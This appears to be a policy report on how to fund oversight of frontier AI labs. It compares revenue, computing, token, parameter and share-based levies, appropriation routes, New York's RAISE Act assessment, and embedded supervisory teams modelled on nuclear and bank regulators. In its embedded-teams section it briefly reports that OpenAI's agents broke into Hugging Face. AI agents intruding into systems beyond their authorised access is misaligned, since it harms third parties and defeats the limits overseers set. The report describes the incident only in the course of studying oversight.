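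A fixed charge per token is heaviest, relative to price, on the cheapest models. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 2% to the price of a model that costs $25 per million tokens, and doubles the price of one that costs 50 cents. The expensive models are usually more capable, and they need more oversight. The tax would also become heavier relative to price if prices fell.

Irwin and colleagues avoid this by charging a percentage of the customer's bill, which makes the token tax a tax on revenue from the use of models. They would also tax only final consumption, so a company using a model to serve its own customers would pay nothing. This exemption follows Korinek and Lockwood's advice, but it would remove many of the labs' business customers from the tax base.

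Tokens are hard to count because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and some generate reasoning that customers never see. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" and raised the same doubt about tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud companies check the labs' counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers concede that nobody yet has reliable methods for the outside checks or the standard amounts. Until those methods exist, tax inspectors would need much the same access as an embedded regulator.

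Loss-making labs would owe a token tax in full, and customers would probably bear most of it. But a tax on tokens sold would miss training and a lab's internal use, and Google could avoid part of it by giving model output away inside its other products.

A small error in a token tax's unit can also change the size of the tax greatly. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process. If a unit is one token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, at least 200 times Cuban's rate.

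### Model size

The tax attorney Andrew Leahey has proposed taxing models by their parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and putting the money in a national investment fund. He compares the tax to Alaska's charge on oil, except that the resource companies extract is human knowledge. He suggests rates in the millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter and expects each large model to raise tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But a model with a trillion parameters would owe only $10 at a billionth of a penny per parameter and $10,000 at a millionth. If each of the three labs had one such model, raising $105 million would take a rate about 3,500 times the higher of these.

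Parameter count has deeper problems as a tax base. The leading labs rarely publish it, and a lab could get a more capable model by training a smaller one for longer. Two models of the same size would owe the same tax even if one had a thousand users and the other a billion, so the tax would be heaviest, relative to revenue, for labs with few customers and for open-weight developers who sell nothing. But because the tax falls on the model itself, nobody has to separate Google's AI business from the rest of its accounts.

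Size is better used to decide who must pay. Thomas would apply his scheme to any developer maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold only a handful of models exceed. He would let the supervisor update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

### Company shares

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a tax that companies would pay in their own shares. Companies with more than $200 million a year from AI would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving the existing owners' stake. It would also owe the fund matching shares each time it issued more, including to employees.

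Loss-making labs could pay this tax as easily as profitable ones. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) pointed out that they include pension savers. Sanders would require companies like Google to separate their AI business from everything else within 90 days. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. Axios doubted that a large technology company could clearly distinguish its AI business from the rest.

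Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* values the fund's stake at about $7 trillion. The bill authorises spending 5% of the fund's value a year, or about $350 billion, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and education. It does not include oversight among these uses, although the commission managing the fund would vote its shares and choose directors with public safety as one of its goals.

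A far smaller stake could pay for oversight. At 5% a year, $105 million requires a fund of $2.1 billion, about 0.12% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. But the overseers need cash, and a growing lab may pay no dividends. The fund would then have to borrow or sell shares, and under Sanders's bill no distribution may require a sale. The oversight body's budget would also depend on the labs' share prices, so warning about a dangerous model could reduce its own funding. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that a government cannot neutrally regulate an AI company it partly owns.

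The table compares the six bases as sources of oversight funding, using the invented figures for computing and profit.

| Base | Charge that raises $105 million | Link to oversight work | Easiest way to shrink it | Does a loss-making lab pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1% | Fair, but misses internal use | Bundle AI with other products | Yes |
| Profit | 1.75%, all from one lab | Weak | Move profit abroad, or keep investing | No |
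| Computing spend | 0.175% | Good | Run models abroad | Yes |
| Tokens sold | About half a cent per million, on Cuban's volume | Fair, but misses training and internal use | Undercount, or give output away | Yes |
| Model size | $35 million for each trillion-parameter model | Weak | Train smaller models for longer | Yes |
| Shares | A $2.1 billion stake paying 5% a year | Weak | Reorganise the company | Yes |

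The main options for an oversight levy are taxing revenue and taxing computing. A revenue tax is simpler to collect, but a computing tax covers more of what overseers need to watch and also reaches open-weight models. A government could start with revenue and add computing once it could reliably measure what companies use in their own data centers.

### Setting the rate

The tax rate is the target budget divided by the tax base. For the three labs, that is $105 million divided by $105 billion in revenue, or 0.1%. This rate stays correct only if the overseers' costs grow as fast as revenue. With the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, costs grow more slowly than revenue, so a fixed rate soon collects too much.

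| Combined revenue | Levy at 0.1% | Budget needed | Difference | Rate that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $63 billion (down 40%) | $63 million | $81 million | $18 million short | 0.129% |
| $105 billion | $105 million | $105 million | none | 0.100% |
| $210 billion (doubled) | $210 million | $149 million | $61 million over | 0.071% |
| $840 billion (eightfold) | $840 million | $297 million | $543 million over | 0.035% |

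The last column comes from a short formula:

new rate = old rate × growth^(e − 1)

Growth is the new revenue divided by the old, and e is the elasticity. When revenue doubles and e is 0.5, the rate should be multiplied by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. When revenue falls by 40%, the rate should rise by 29%, unless the body has savings to draw on. If e is 1, the rate stays the same.

Rising pay uses up some of the excess. If revenue doubles and pay rises by half, the body needs $191 million and the levy raises only $19 million more than that. A government that charged the levy on the previous year's accounts would collect $105 million in the year revenue doubled, $44 million less than the body needs even without the pay rise.

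A legislature could reduce the overshoot by writing into law a rate that falls as the labs' combined revenue grows. Charging 0.1% on the first $105 billion and 0.04% on the next $105 billion would raise $147 million when revenue doubles, almost exactly what the body needs. Lower rates would apply beyond that, and each lab would pay its share of the total. Officials could instead reset the rate every year to match an approved budget. That would be more accurate but would turn the levy into a cost-recovery assessment, and someone would again have to approve each increase.

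### Small labs, open-weight developers and location

A 0.1% levy is unlikely to change which lab wins a market, because every lab pays the same share of its sales. Exempting labs with revenue under $5 billion could cause more trouble, because a lab that reached the limit would suddenly owe $5 million and might delay sales or split itself in two to avoid it. An allowance works better, because a new lab would pay nothing at first and then a little more with each extra sale. If every lab's first $1 billion of revenue were free of the levy, the rate would have to rise to about 0.103% to raise the same amount. The smallest lab would pay $4.1 million instead of $5 million, and the largest would pay $0.7 million more.

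Open-weight developers are harder to tax because they may earn nothing when other companies run their models, yet those models still need testing. Cuban would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That condition makes sense for a tax about jobs, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Thomas's charge on computing would suit oversight better, though it too would miss companies that run models on their own machines.

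Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, attacked Cuban's proposal as a tax on American companies that would make foreign models more attractive. His objection is strong when only domestic labs pay, but much weaker against a levy on all sales or all computing in a country, since foreign labs would owe the same. But a country that taxes mostly American labs may face retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and suggest that several countries should act together.

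Labs might also move. Irwin and colleagues cite research suggesting that innovative firms favour countries with lower taxes, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies could shift data centers, model training or reported profits abroad. A levy that only funds oversight would give labs little reason to leave. The largest of the hypothetical labs would save $60 million a year by moving, about the pay of 60 engineers, and it would save nothing if the levy applied to sales regardless of where the seller was based. Sanders's tax would create a much bigger incentive, which is presumably why his bill would treat many companies that reincorporate abroad as American.

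### The case against a tax on AI alone

Some economists think governments should not tax AI separately. Holtz-Eakin argues that AI produces income and consumption, which governments already know how to tax. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that an AI excise tax would hurt innovation and competitiveness, and that countries should extend their value-added taxes to more digital services instead. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for, and doubt that a specific AI tax would raise enough to do what its supporters hope.

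Much of this applies to taxes that would replace lost payroll tax revenue. Payroll tax raises about $1.8 trillion a year for the US government, and an oversight levy needs to raise less than one ten-thousandth of that.

A different objection is that the sum is too small to need its own tax. The federal government expects to collect about $404 billion in corporate tax in 2026, and $105 million is less than 0.03% of that. The government could pay for oversight from existing taxes, without defining an AI company, auditing its returns or fighting it in court. The public also benefits from preventing an AI disaster, which is a reason for all taxpayers to contribute.

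One argument for a levy is that the labs create the need for oversight and keep most of the profit from the activity that requires it. A levy also spares the overseers an annual argument over their budget, and in the United States it may be easier to pass than a new regulatory law. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve tax measures by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a larger one. These are good reasons for a levy, but a government that reliably funds oversight from general taxes needs one much less.

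### A general tax or an earmarked levy

A government that taxes the labs must also choose between reserving the money for oversight and paying it into the treasury. The treasury is the better choice if the tax raises more than oversight needs. After an eightfold rise in the labs' revenue, a 0.1% levy would collect $543 million more than the overseers needed. The treasury could spend that on schools or tax cuts, while an oversight body that received all of it would have little reason to spend carefully. If the treasury funded oversight, the oversight budget would also not have to fall when the labs' sales did.

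A general tax, however, leaves the overseers dependent on appropriations. The government could instead reserve the revenue for oversight, though Faivre and Cen point out that this would stop it from moving the money to more urgent needs. The case for reserving the revenue is stronger here than for most taxes, because the sum is small and oversight is easy to postpone until something goes wrong.

A capped levy combines the two. The law would reserve the proceeds for oversight up to a limit and send the rest to the treasury. The limit could rise each year with the square root of the labs' revenue and with their staff's pay, without a new vote. If revenue doubled, the oversight body would get $149 million and the treasury $61 million. A review every two years could correct the formula. But a legislature may still have to vote each year to release the reserved money.

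## Getting the money to the regulator

Before a lab's payment can fund oversight, someone has to set the total that the oversight body may spend, and someone has to give it legal permission to spend. In the United States, the Constitution requires that permission, since no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress can pass a standing appropriation, which lets an agency keep spending from a named source year after year until Congress changes the law. Whether an oversight law includes a standing appropriation can matter more than the rate it charges labs.

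### Three routes from a lab to an overseer's payroll

With a general tax, the government proposes a budget for the oversight body, committees amend it, and the legislature votes on it, regardless of how much the labs have paid. If legislators miss the deadline, a US agency either operates under a stopgap law, usually at the previous year's funding level, or largely shuts down.

The tax office credits a levy to a fund reserved for oversight. If the law includes a standing appropriation, the oversight body can spend whatever arrives. Otherwise the legislature decides each year how much to release, and the rest stays in the fund. American shippers, for example, pay a harbor maintenance tax of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. For years Congress released less than the tax raised, and by 2019 the fund held about $9 billion that ports could have used for dredging.

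Under a cost-recovery assessment, the oversight body estimates how much money it will need next year and gets the total approved by whoever the law names, such as its own board, a minister or the legislature. It then bills the labs and usually corrects any surplus or shortfall in the following year's bills.

The table applies these rules to the three invented labs after their combined revenue doubles from $105 billion to $210 billion. The oversight body's budget was $105 million before the increase.

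| Arrangement | Collected from the labs | What the body can spend without a new decision | Who can raise its spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tax of 0.1%, then a yearly appropriation | $210 million | Nothing once the current appropriation ends | Legislature |
| Levy of 0.1%, standing appropriation | $210 million | $210 million | It rises automatically |
| Levy of 0.1%, released by a yearly vote | $210 million | Nothing once the current release ends | Legislature |
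| Assessment, standing appropriation | $105 million | $105 million | Oversight body |
| Assessment, limited by a yearly vote | $105 million at most | Nothing once the current approval ends | Legislature |

Only the levy with a standing appropriation grows automatically. An assessment with a standing appropriation grows only if the head of the oversight body raises it, but the head knows how much work the body has. If the work has grown by 41%, the body can raise its budget to $149 million and bill the labs for that amount, without collecting the extra $61 million that the levy would bring in.

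### New York's assessment on frontier labs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes a cost-recovery assessment on frontier labs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires labs to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer these requirements.

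The New York State Senate's amended bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, charges only "large frontier developers". It defines them as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large technology company can't avoid the charge by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. An independent lab below the revenue threshold owes nothing, even if it has raised billions of dollars.

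One sentence in section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the department to charge these companies "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. The section has no formula for the shares and no cap on the total. The shares could be equal, or based on worldwide revenue, New York revenue or the hours officials spend on each lab.

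The choice of how to split the bill makes a large difference to small labs. New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for the systems and staff needed to carry out the act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. If the department billed all of it to the three invented labs in equal shares, each would pay about $3.5 million. If it billed them in proportion to revenue, they would pay $5.9 million, $4.0 million and $0.5 million, from largest lab to smallest. The square-root rule, which comes closer to the work each lab causes, would give $4.9 million, $4.0 million and $1.4 million.

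The department will probably have to set the formula by regulation. This took it about a year for cryptocurrency companies. In 2022, state legislators gave it the power to bill those companies for supervision, and it adopted its final rule in April 2023.

The legislature and the department seem to share control over the total. Section 1428 lets the department recover whatever the work costs, but the state constitution forbids any payment from state funds without an appropriation, which lasts at most two years. The legislature therefore limits what the office can spend, and the department can bill the labs for it. This spares taxpayers the cost, but the budget doesn't grow with the industry unless Albany votes for more. The $10.4 million budget is about the size of the federal center's and a tenth of what the worked example assumes.

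Refusing to pay would be risky for a lab because Section 1428 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without "paying the required share". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also highlights this condition. The financial penalties are weaker. The office can charge an amount equal to the unpaid assessment, plus $1,000 a day if the lab hasn't filed its disclosure statement. Over a year, the daily penalty adds up to $365,000, which the largest of the invented labs earns in about three minutes.

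The department has spent the months before the start date setting up the office. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other department staff were already working on the act, and more full-time hires were due within months (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). In November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that month, lists assessments among the items developers should put in their calendars but gives no amounts.

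The state also has money that doesn't come from labs' fees. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, has $55 million in donations and capital and will help the office review the labs' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This is more than five times the act's reported budget, though some of it will presumably be spent on buildings and computers.

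The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that two New York legislators introduced in October 2026, would give the office much more to do. The office could limit the computing power that labs use for training or automated AI research, and state-licensed examiners would check the labs' safety practices, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would also cover frontier labs that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, even if they have no products. If these duties and definitions become part of the existing act, its payment clause would let the department bill the labs for the extra work, but the legislature would still have to approve the spending.

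### California's proposed fund

*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot measure, would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission with the power to delay a lab's expansion of its models' capabilities. The commission would have collected its own income, all of it from the companies it regulated. Labs would have paid a registration fee of $250,000 to $5 million, depending on their revenue from California. This fee would have counted towards their first annual charge, which the commission would have set at up to 0.5% of that revenue, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $20 million per company. Labs without revenue would have paid according to their research spending in the state.

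The measure also let the state advance the commission up to $10 million if registration fees weren't enough to set it up. The commission would repay the advance with interest from the first annual assessments. Its staff could earn more than the usual state salaries.

Its weak point was the maximum of $20 million per lab. Suppose the three invented labs each earn a tenth of their revenue in California, or $6 billion, $4 billion and $0.5 billion. At the top rate they would owe $20 million, $20 million and $2.5 million, a total of $42.5 million. That fits *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), in which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office put the commission's costs in the tens of millions of dollars a year and expected the fees, assessments and penalties to cover them. If the labs' revenue then rose eightfold, all three would reach the maximum and the commission could collect only $60 million,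 an increase of 41%.

The clause creating the fund reserved it "for exclusive use" in administering the act. It didn't include the phrase "continuously appropriated", which California laws commonly use to let an agency spend without a yearly vote. The commission might therefore have needed the legislature's permission each year to spend the money.

The measure never reached voters. Its proponent, Alexander Oldham, withdrew it on 26 February 2026, three weeks after the state cleared him to start gathering the 546,651 valid signatures it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Oldham, who had worked in his family's boat-chartering business, wrote his proposals with help from chatbots and without lawyers. OpenAI had asked California's campaign-finance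 watchdog to investigate his connections to the technology industry.

### How Europe bills online platforms

The European Union and Britain already charge technology companies for the cost of supervising them, though this supervision covers content on online platforms, not AI safety. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates the yearly cost, which was about €45 million for 2023, and divides it among the services based on their average monthly users. The act caps a company's fee at 0.05% of its previous year's worldwide net income.

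Net income is profit, so a company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta and TikTok complained that this unfairly burdened profitable companies, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025).

Under the same cap, a fee on frontier labs would cover very little of the regulator's budget. In the earlier hypothetical, the largest lab makes a $6 billion profit and the other two lose money. The largest would pay at most $3 million and the others nothing, leaving $102 million of the $105 million budget unfunded. The cap works for platforms because the biggest are very profitable and cost little to supervise.

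On 10 September 2025, Meta and TikTok won their case in the EU's General Court, which annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, which told each company what it owed. The court ruled that the method belonged in a delegated act, a kind of EU legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. But it accepted that the Commission could use a common counting method, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database on European media law.

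The companies still had to pay, because the court found no error in the obligation itself and kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission had at most 12 months from the date the judgments became final, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Without an appeal, that period would have ended in late November 2026. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024.

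An AI law could avoid this kind of dispute by defining the measure it bases charges on. The risk of a dispute is greater for labs than for platforms, because there is no settled way to count tokens or the computing that labs use internally. A regulator that chose its own method could face a lawsuit from every lab whose bill went up.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges on revenue instead. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets it recover the cost of regulating online services from the larger providers. Providers with at least £250 million of worldwide revenue from the services it regulates must pay, unless their revenue linked to the UK is below £10 million. The first year of charges is 2026–27. Providers pay whether or not they make a profit, and Ofcom can raise the total as its work grows.

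The government caps Ofcom's spending, so ministers can restrain its budget even though companies pay for it. The act also dealt with the several years Ofcom spent preparing before it could bill anyone. Ofcom paid for that work by keeping some of the radio licence fees it collects, which would otherwise have gone to the Treasury, and it can recover the costs from the platforms over later years.

### When companies pay but legislators hold back the money

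Legislators can limit a regulator's budget even when the companies it oversees pay for it, as happened with the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies buy home loans from American lenders and turn many of them into investments guaranteed against default. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to supervise them and had them pay its entire budget. But the office could collect only as much as Congress allowed in each year's spending acts.

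The two companies funded the office, so limiting its budget saved taxpayers nothing. But Congress set that budget each year, and the companies, which were among Washington's most powerful lobbyists, could use the process to keep their regulator small. The office's directors repeatedly asked Congress to let them set their own budget, as bank regulators did. The budget was about $30 million in 2003, when an accounting scandal broke at Freddie Mac. A similar scandal followed at Fannie Mae, and by 2005 Congress had roughly doubled the budget.

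Congress removed the yearly limit in July 2008, when it replaced the office with the Federal Housing Finance Agency and let the new agency bill the companies without an annual vote. The change came too late to help, because less than six weeks later the government took control of both companies. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them. More money for the old office might not have prevented this, because the law also set the companies' capital requirements very low.

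New York's assessment has the same basic structure as the old Fannie and Freddie arrangement. The labs pay, and legislators set how much the office may spend. To avoid the same result, a state legislature could add a standing appropriation to the act, up to a limit that rises as the labs grow.

Government shutdowns are a simpler test of whether fees protect a regulator. For 43 days in October and November 2025, much of the US government closed because Congress hadn't passed the laws to fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, sent home more than 90% of its staff. Fees on securities trades cover its cost to taxpayers, but it can't spend without an annual appropriation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and bills them for the work, continued as usual because it needs no annual vote. So did the Federal Deposit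 Insurance Corporation, which is funded mainly by the premiums that banks pay.

An AI oversight body that closed for 43 days would lose about 12% of the year. During that time, labs would keep training and releasing models, and incident reports would go unread.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces US rules on loans and credit cards, has a standing source of money outside the annual budget. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis. Each quarter its director asks the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve has to pay, up to a ceiling. The ceiling was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, and it rises each year with a measure of government workers' pay, regardless of how much the financial industry grows.

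An association of payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution because Congress no longer voted on the bureau's money. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for stated purposes. The decision removes much of the constitutional doubt about giving an AI oversight body a standing appropriation from a levy. Congress would have to name the source and the purpose, and a ceiling like the bureau's would make the law easier to defend in court.

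Congress could still cut the bureau's funding after the ruling, and in July 2025 it lowered the ceiling from 12% to 6.5%. That reduced the most the bureau could draw that fiscal year from about $823 million to about $446 million. Congress used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and a later Congress could cut a levy on AI labs the same way.

The bureau was also vulnerable to its own leadership. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve, which had been running losses since 2022, could pay the bureau only out of profits. A federal judge rejected that reading at the end of December. A standing appropriation protects an agency when legislators do nothing, but a hostile director can still decline to request or spend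 the money. An automatic transfer would be safer than a request, because the agency would at least receive the money.

The bureau's funding also depended on another institution's accounts, and a change in those accounts gave the bureau's opponents a legal argument. An AI levy paid directly into a reserved fund would be less exposed to this kind of challenge than one that passes through another agency's surplus.

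### How much control legislators should keep

Annual votes have advantages. An AI oversight body might be able to delay a product worth billions of dollars, so elected politicians should have some way to restrain it. An agency with guaranteed income may keep doing work that no longer matters, and has less need to explain itself. Legislators can also use the annual budget to help an agency, as Congress did for the housing regulator and Britain did for the AI Security Institute.

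The main argument against annual votes is that they let a cut happen without anyone proposing one. If Congress deadlocks, the agency closes or gets the same amount as last year, even if the labs have doubled in size. Lobbyists also find it easier to hold down one line in a large spending bill than to repeal a funding law in public. With a standing appropriation, the agency keeps its money during a deadlock, and its opponents need a majority to cut it.

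Legislators can also control an agency by confirming its leaders, requiring independent audits and limiting its budget. They can make the funding law expire every few years, as Congress does with the fees that drug companies pay for reviews of their products. An expiry date gives the labs bargaining power, because the regulator would need a new law to keep its funding. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the old formula in force until they agree on a new one.

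An assessment could have the same kind of rising limit as a capped levy, with a standing appropriation up to that amount. The oversight body would publish its budget and bill the labs only for what it planned to spend. It would need a vote only to exceed the limit.

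## Stationing regulators inside labs and billing the labs for them

When a regulator bills companies for its costs, most of the bill is usually for staff. A regulator that assigns a permanent team to each company knows which company to charge for almost every hour of work. American nuclear regulators have charged reactor owners this way for decades, and bank supervisors keep permanent teams for the largest banks. In 2026, small groups of private researchers began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms that the labs largely set.

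### What an embedded team does

The team's work depends on its rights of access. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes letting supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. Supervisors would want the same evidence that the lab's own safety staff use, such as test results, incident reports and records of what its models did. They would also want to test versions of the models without the usual safeguards, to see what someone who bypassed them could do. To make these rights enforceable, Wills would ban companies from training models above a computing threshold unless they submit to supervision.

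A team's size limits how much of this material it can use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Under the square-root rule, the three invented labs would have permanent teams of 29, 23 and 8 people.

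Embedded regulators spend most days reading, attending meetings and asking questions. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, imagines a few people who join OpenAI's internal chat channels, sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask to talk to executives. They mainly check how the company manages risk, because they can't check every risk themselves. For example, they might find out whether the people who approve a release see the safety results before deciding. Leicht argues that the most dangerous choices may come long before a release, when staff decide how to set up a training run.

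A few times a year the team examines one subject in depth, often with specialists from headquarters. It might repeat a safety test that produced a surprisingly good result, or trace how the lab handled an incident from the first alert to the fix. The regulator can also examine the same subject at every lab at once. If two labs monitor all their internal agents and the third monitors only half of its own, officials who know only the third lab might think half is normal.

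The team then reports to its own headquarters and to the lab's managers and board, giving the lab deadlines for fixing problems. Bank supervisors keep most findings secret, which makes banks more willing to talk but leaves outsiders unable to judge the supervisors. Nuclear inspectors publish theirs. An AI regulator could publish its findings after removing trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

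Finally, somebody needs the power to stop the lab. Wills would let supervisors delay a release, require changes to a model and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's independent evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. It doesn't count a power to stop as real until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. The team inside the lab doesn't need to hold this power itself, but it must be able to reach, within hours, someone who does.

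### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants. It started the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The inspectors work for the commission, but the plant's owner must give them a rent-free office. Federal rules give inspectors the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

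Resident inspectors read the control-room logs, review newly reported faults, attend management meetings and walk around the plant. Specialists from the commission's regional offices visit for longer inspections of subjects such as fire protection. A plant with serious findings gets more inspections, and its owner pays for the extra hours.

In 1987 the commission used its power to stop a plant, shutting down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on shift. The plant stayed closed for about two years. But on-site inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid. Resident inspectors had worked there for years while the damage grew.

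Two inspectors can keep up with a plant because its design hardly changes from year to year, but they would soon fall behind at a lab, which may replace its main model several times a year.

### Teams at the largest banks

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Other agencies had their own teams. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase had about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The hypothetical lab with $60 billion of revenue would have 29 examiners.

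Having 110 examiners did not prevent JPMorgan traders in London from losing more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the traders' portfolio out of some of its routine reports, and that examiners hadn't followed up when figures stopped arriving. Even a large team needs a list of what the company should be sending and someone who notices when it doesn't arrive.

The Comptroller's examiners have traditionally worked inside the largest banks, whereas British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. A lab is more like a bank than a reactor in that most of the evidence is electronic, so officials could review most of it from their own offices. The main exception is close study of a model's weights (its parameters), which officials should do on the lab's own machines because anyone who copied the weights could run the model.

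Bank supervisors can also limit a company without closing it. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, after the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025. An AI regulator could limit a lab's training runs until the lab fixed a problem, and New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would allow something similar.

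In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The cut doesn't directly affect the teams assigned to banks, which work for its regional branches, but those teams rely on Washington to approve serious action. The Federal Reserve charges large banks for supervision, but the law requires it to pass the money to the Treasury, so the fees don't protect its supervisors from cuts.

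### How to bill for a team

The nuclear commission bills each plant by the hour for work on that plant, including most of the residents' time, at a rate it resets every year. The rate in fiscal 2025 was $318, so at 1,500 hours a year one inspector costs about $477,000, which covers the commission's overheads as well as the inspector's pay. Each reactor's owner also pays a flat annual fee, which was a little more than $5 million that year. Two full-time residents would cost less than $1 million, so most of what a plant pays supports work elsewhere, such as research and writing rules.

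A third method, pooled dues, recovers the regulator's costs by charging firms according to their size. The Comptroller of the Currency charges banks based on their assets, with a lower rate on each additional layer of assets. It adds a surcharge of 50% or 100% for banks in poor condition, because they take more work to supervise.

If billed for staff alone, the three invented labs would pay $29 million, $23 million and $8 million, or 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.16% of revenue. The smallest lab's rate is more than three times the largest lab's because eight overseers are a lot for a company with $5 billion in sales. If each overseer works 1,500 hours a year, the labs would pay about $667 an hour per person, more than twice the nuclear rate.

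These bills leave out the $45 million for computing and other costs. The regulator could include that amount in the hourly rate or charge for it separately.

| Way of billing the full $105 million | Largest lab | Middle lab | Smallest lab | Smallest lab's bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the hourly rate | $50 million | $41 million | $14 million | 0.28% |
| Equal flat fees | $35 million | $35 million | $35 million | 0.70% |
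| Pooled dues, by revenue | $60 million | $40 million | $5 million | 0.10% |
| Staff by the hour, other costs by revenue | $55 million | $40 million | $10 million | 0.20% |

Equal flat fees work for reactors because reactors are similar, but the same fees would be hard on a small lab. The combination in the last row is probably the best of these for AI. Each lab pays for its own team of regulators, and the labs that can most easily afford it pay most of the shared costs. Hourly billing gives a lab a reason to cooperate, since it pays for the time officials spend looking for a document it could have handed over. But it also gives the regulator a reason to bill more hours, so someone should audit the timesheets.

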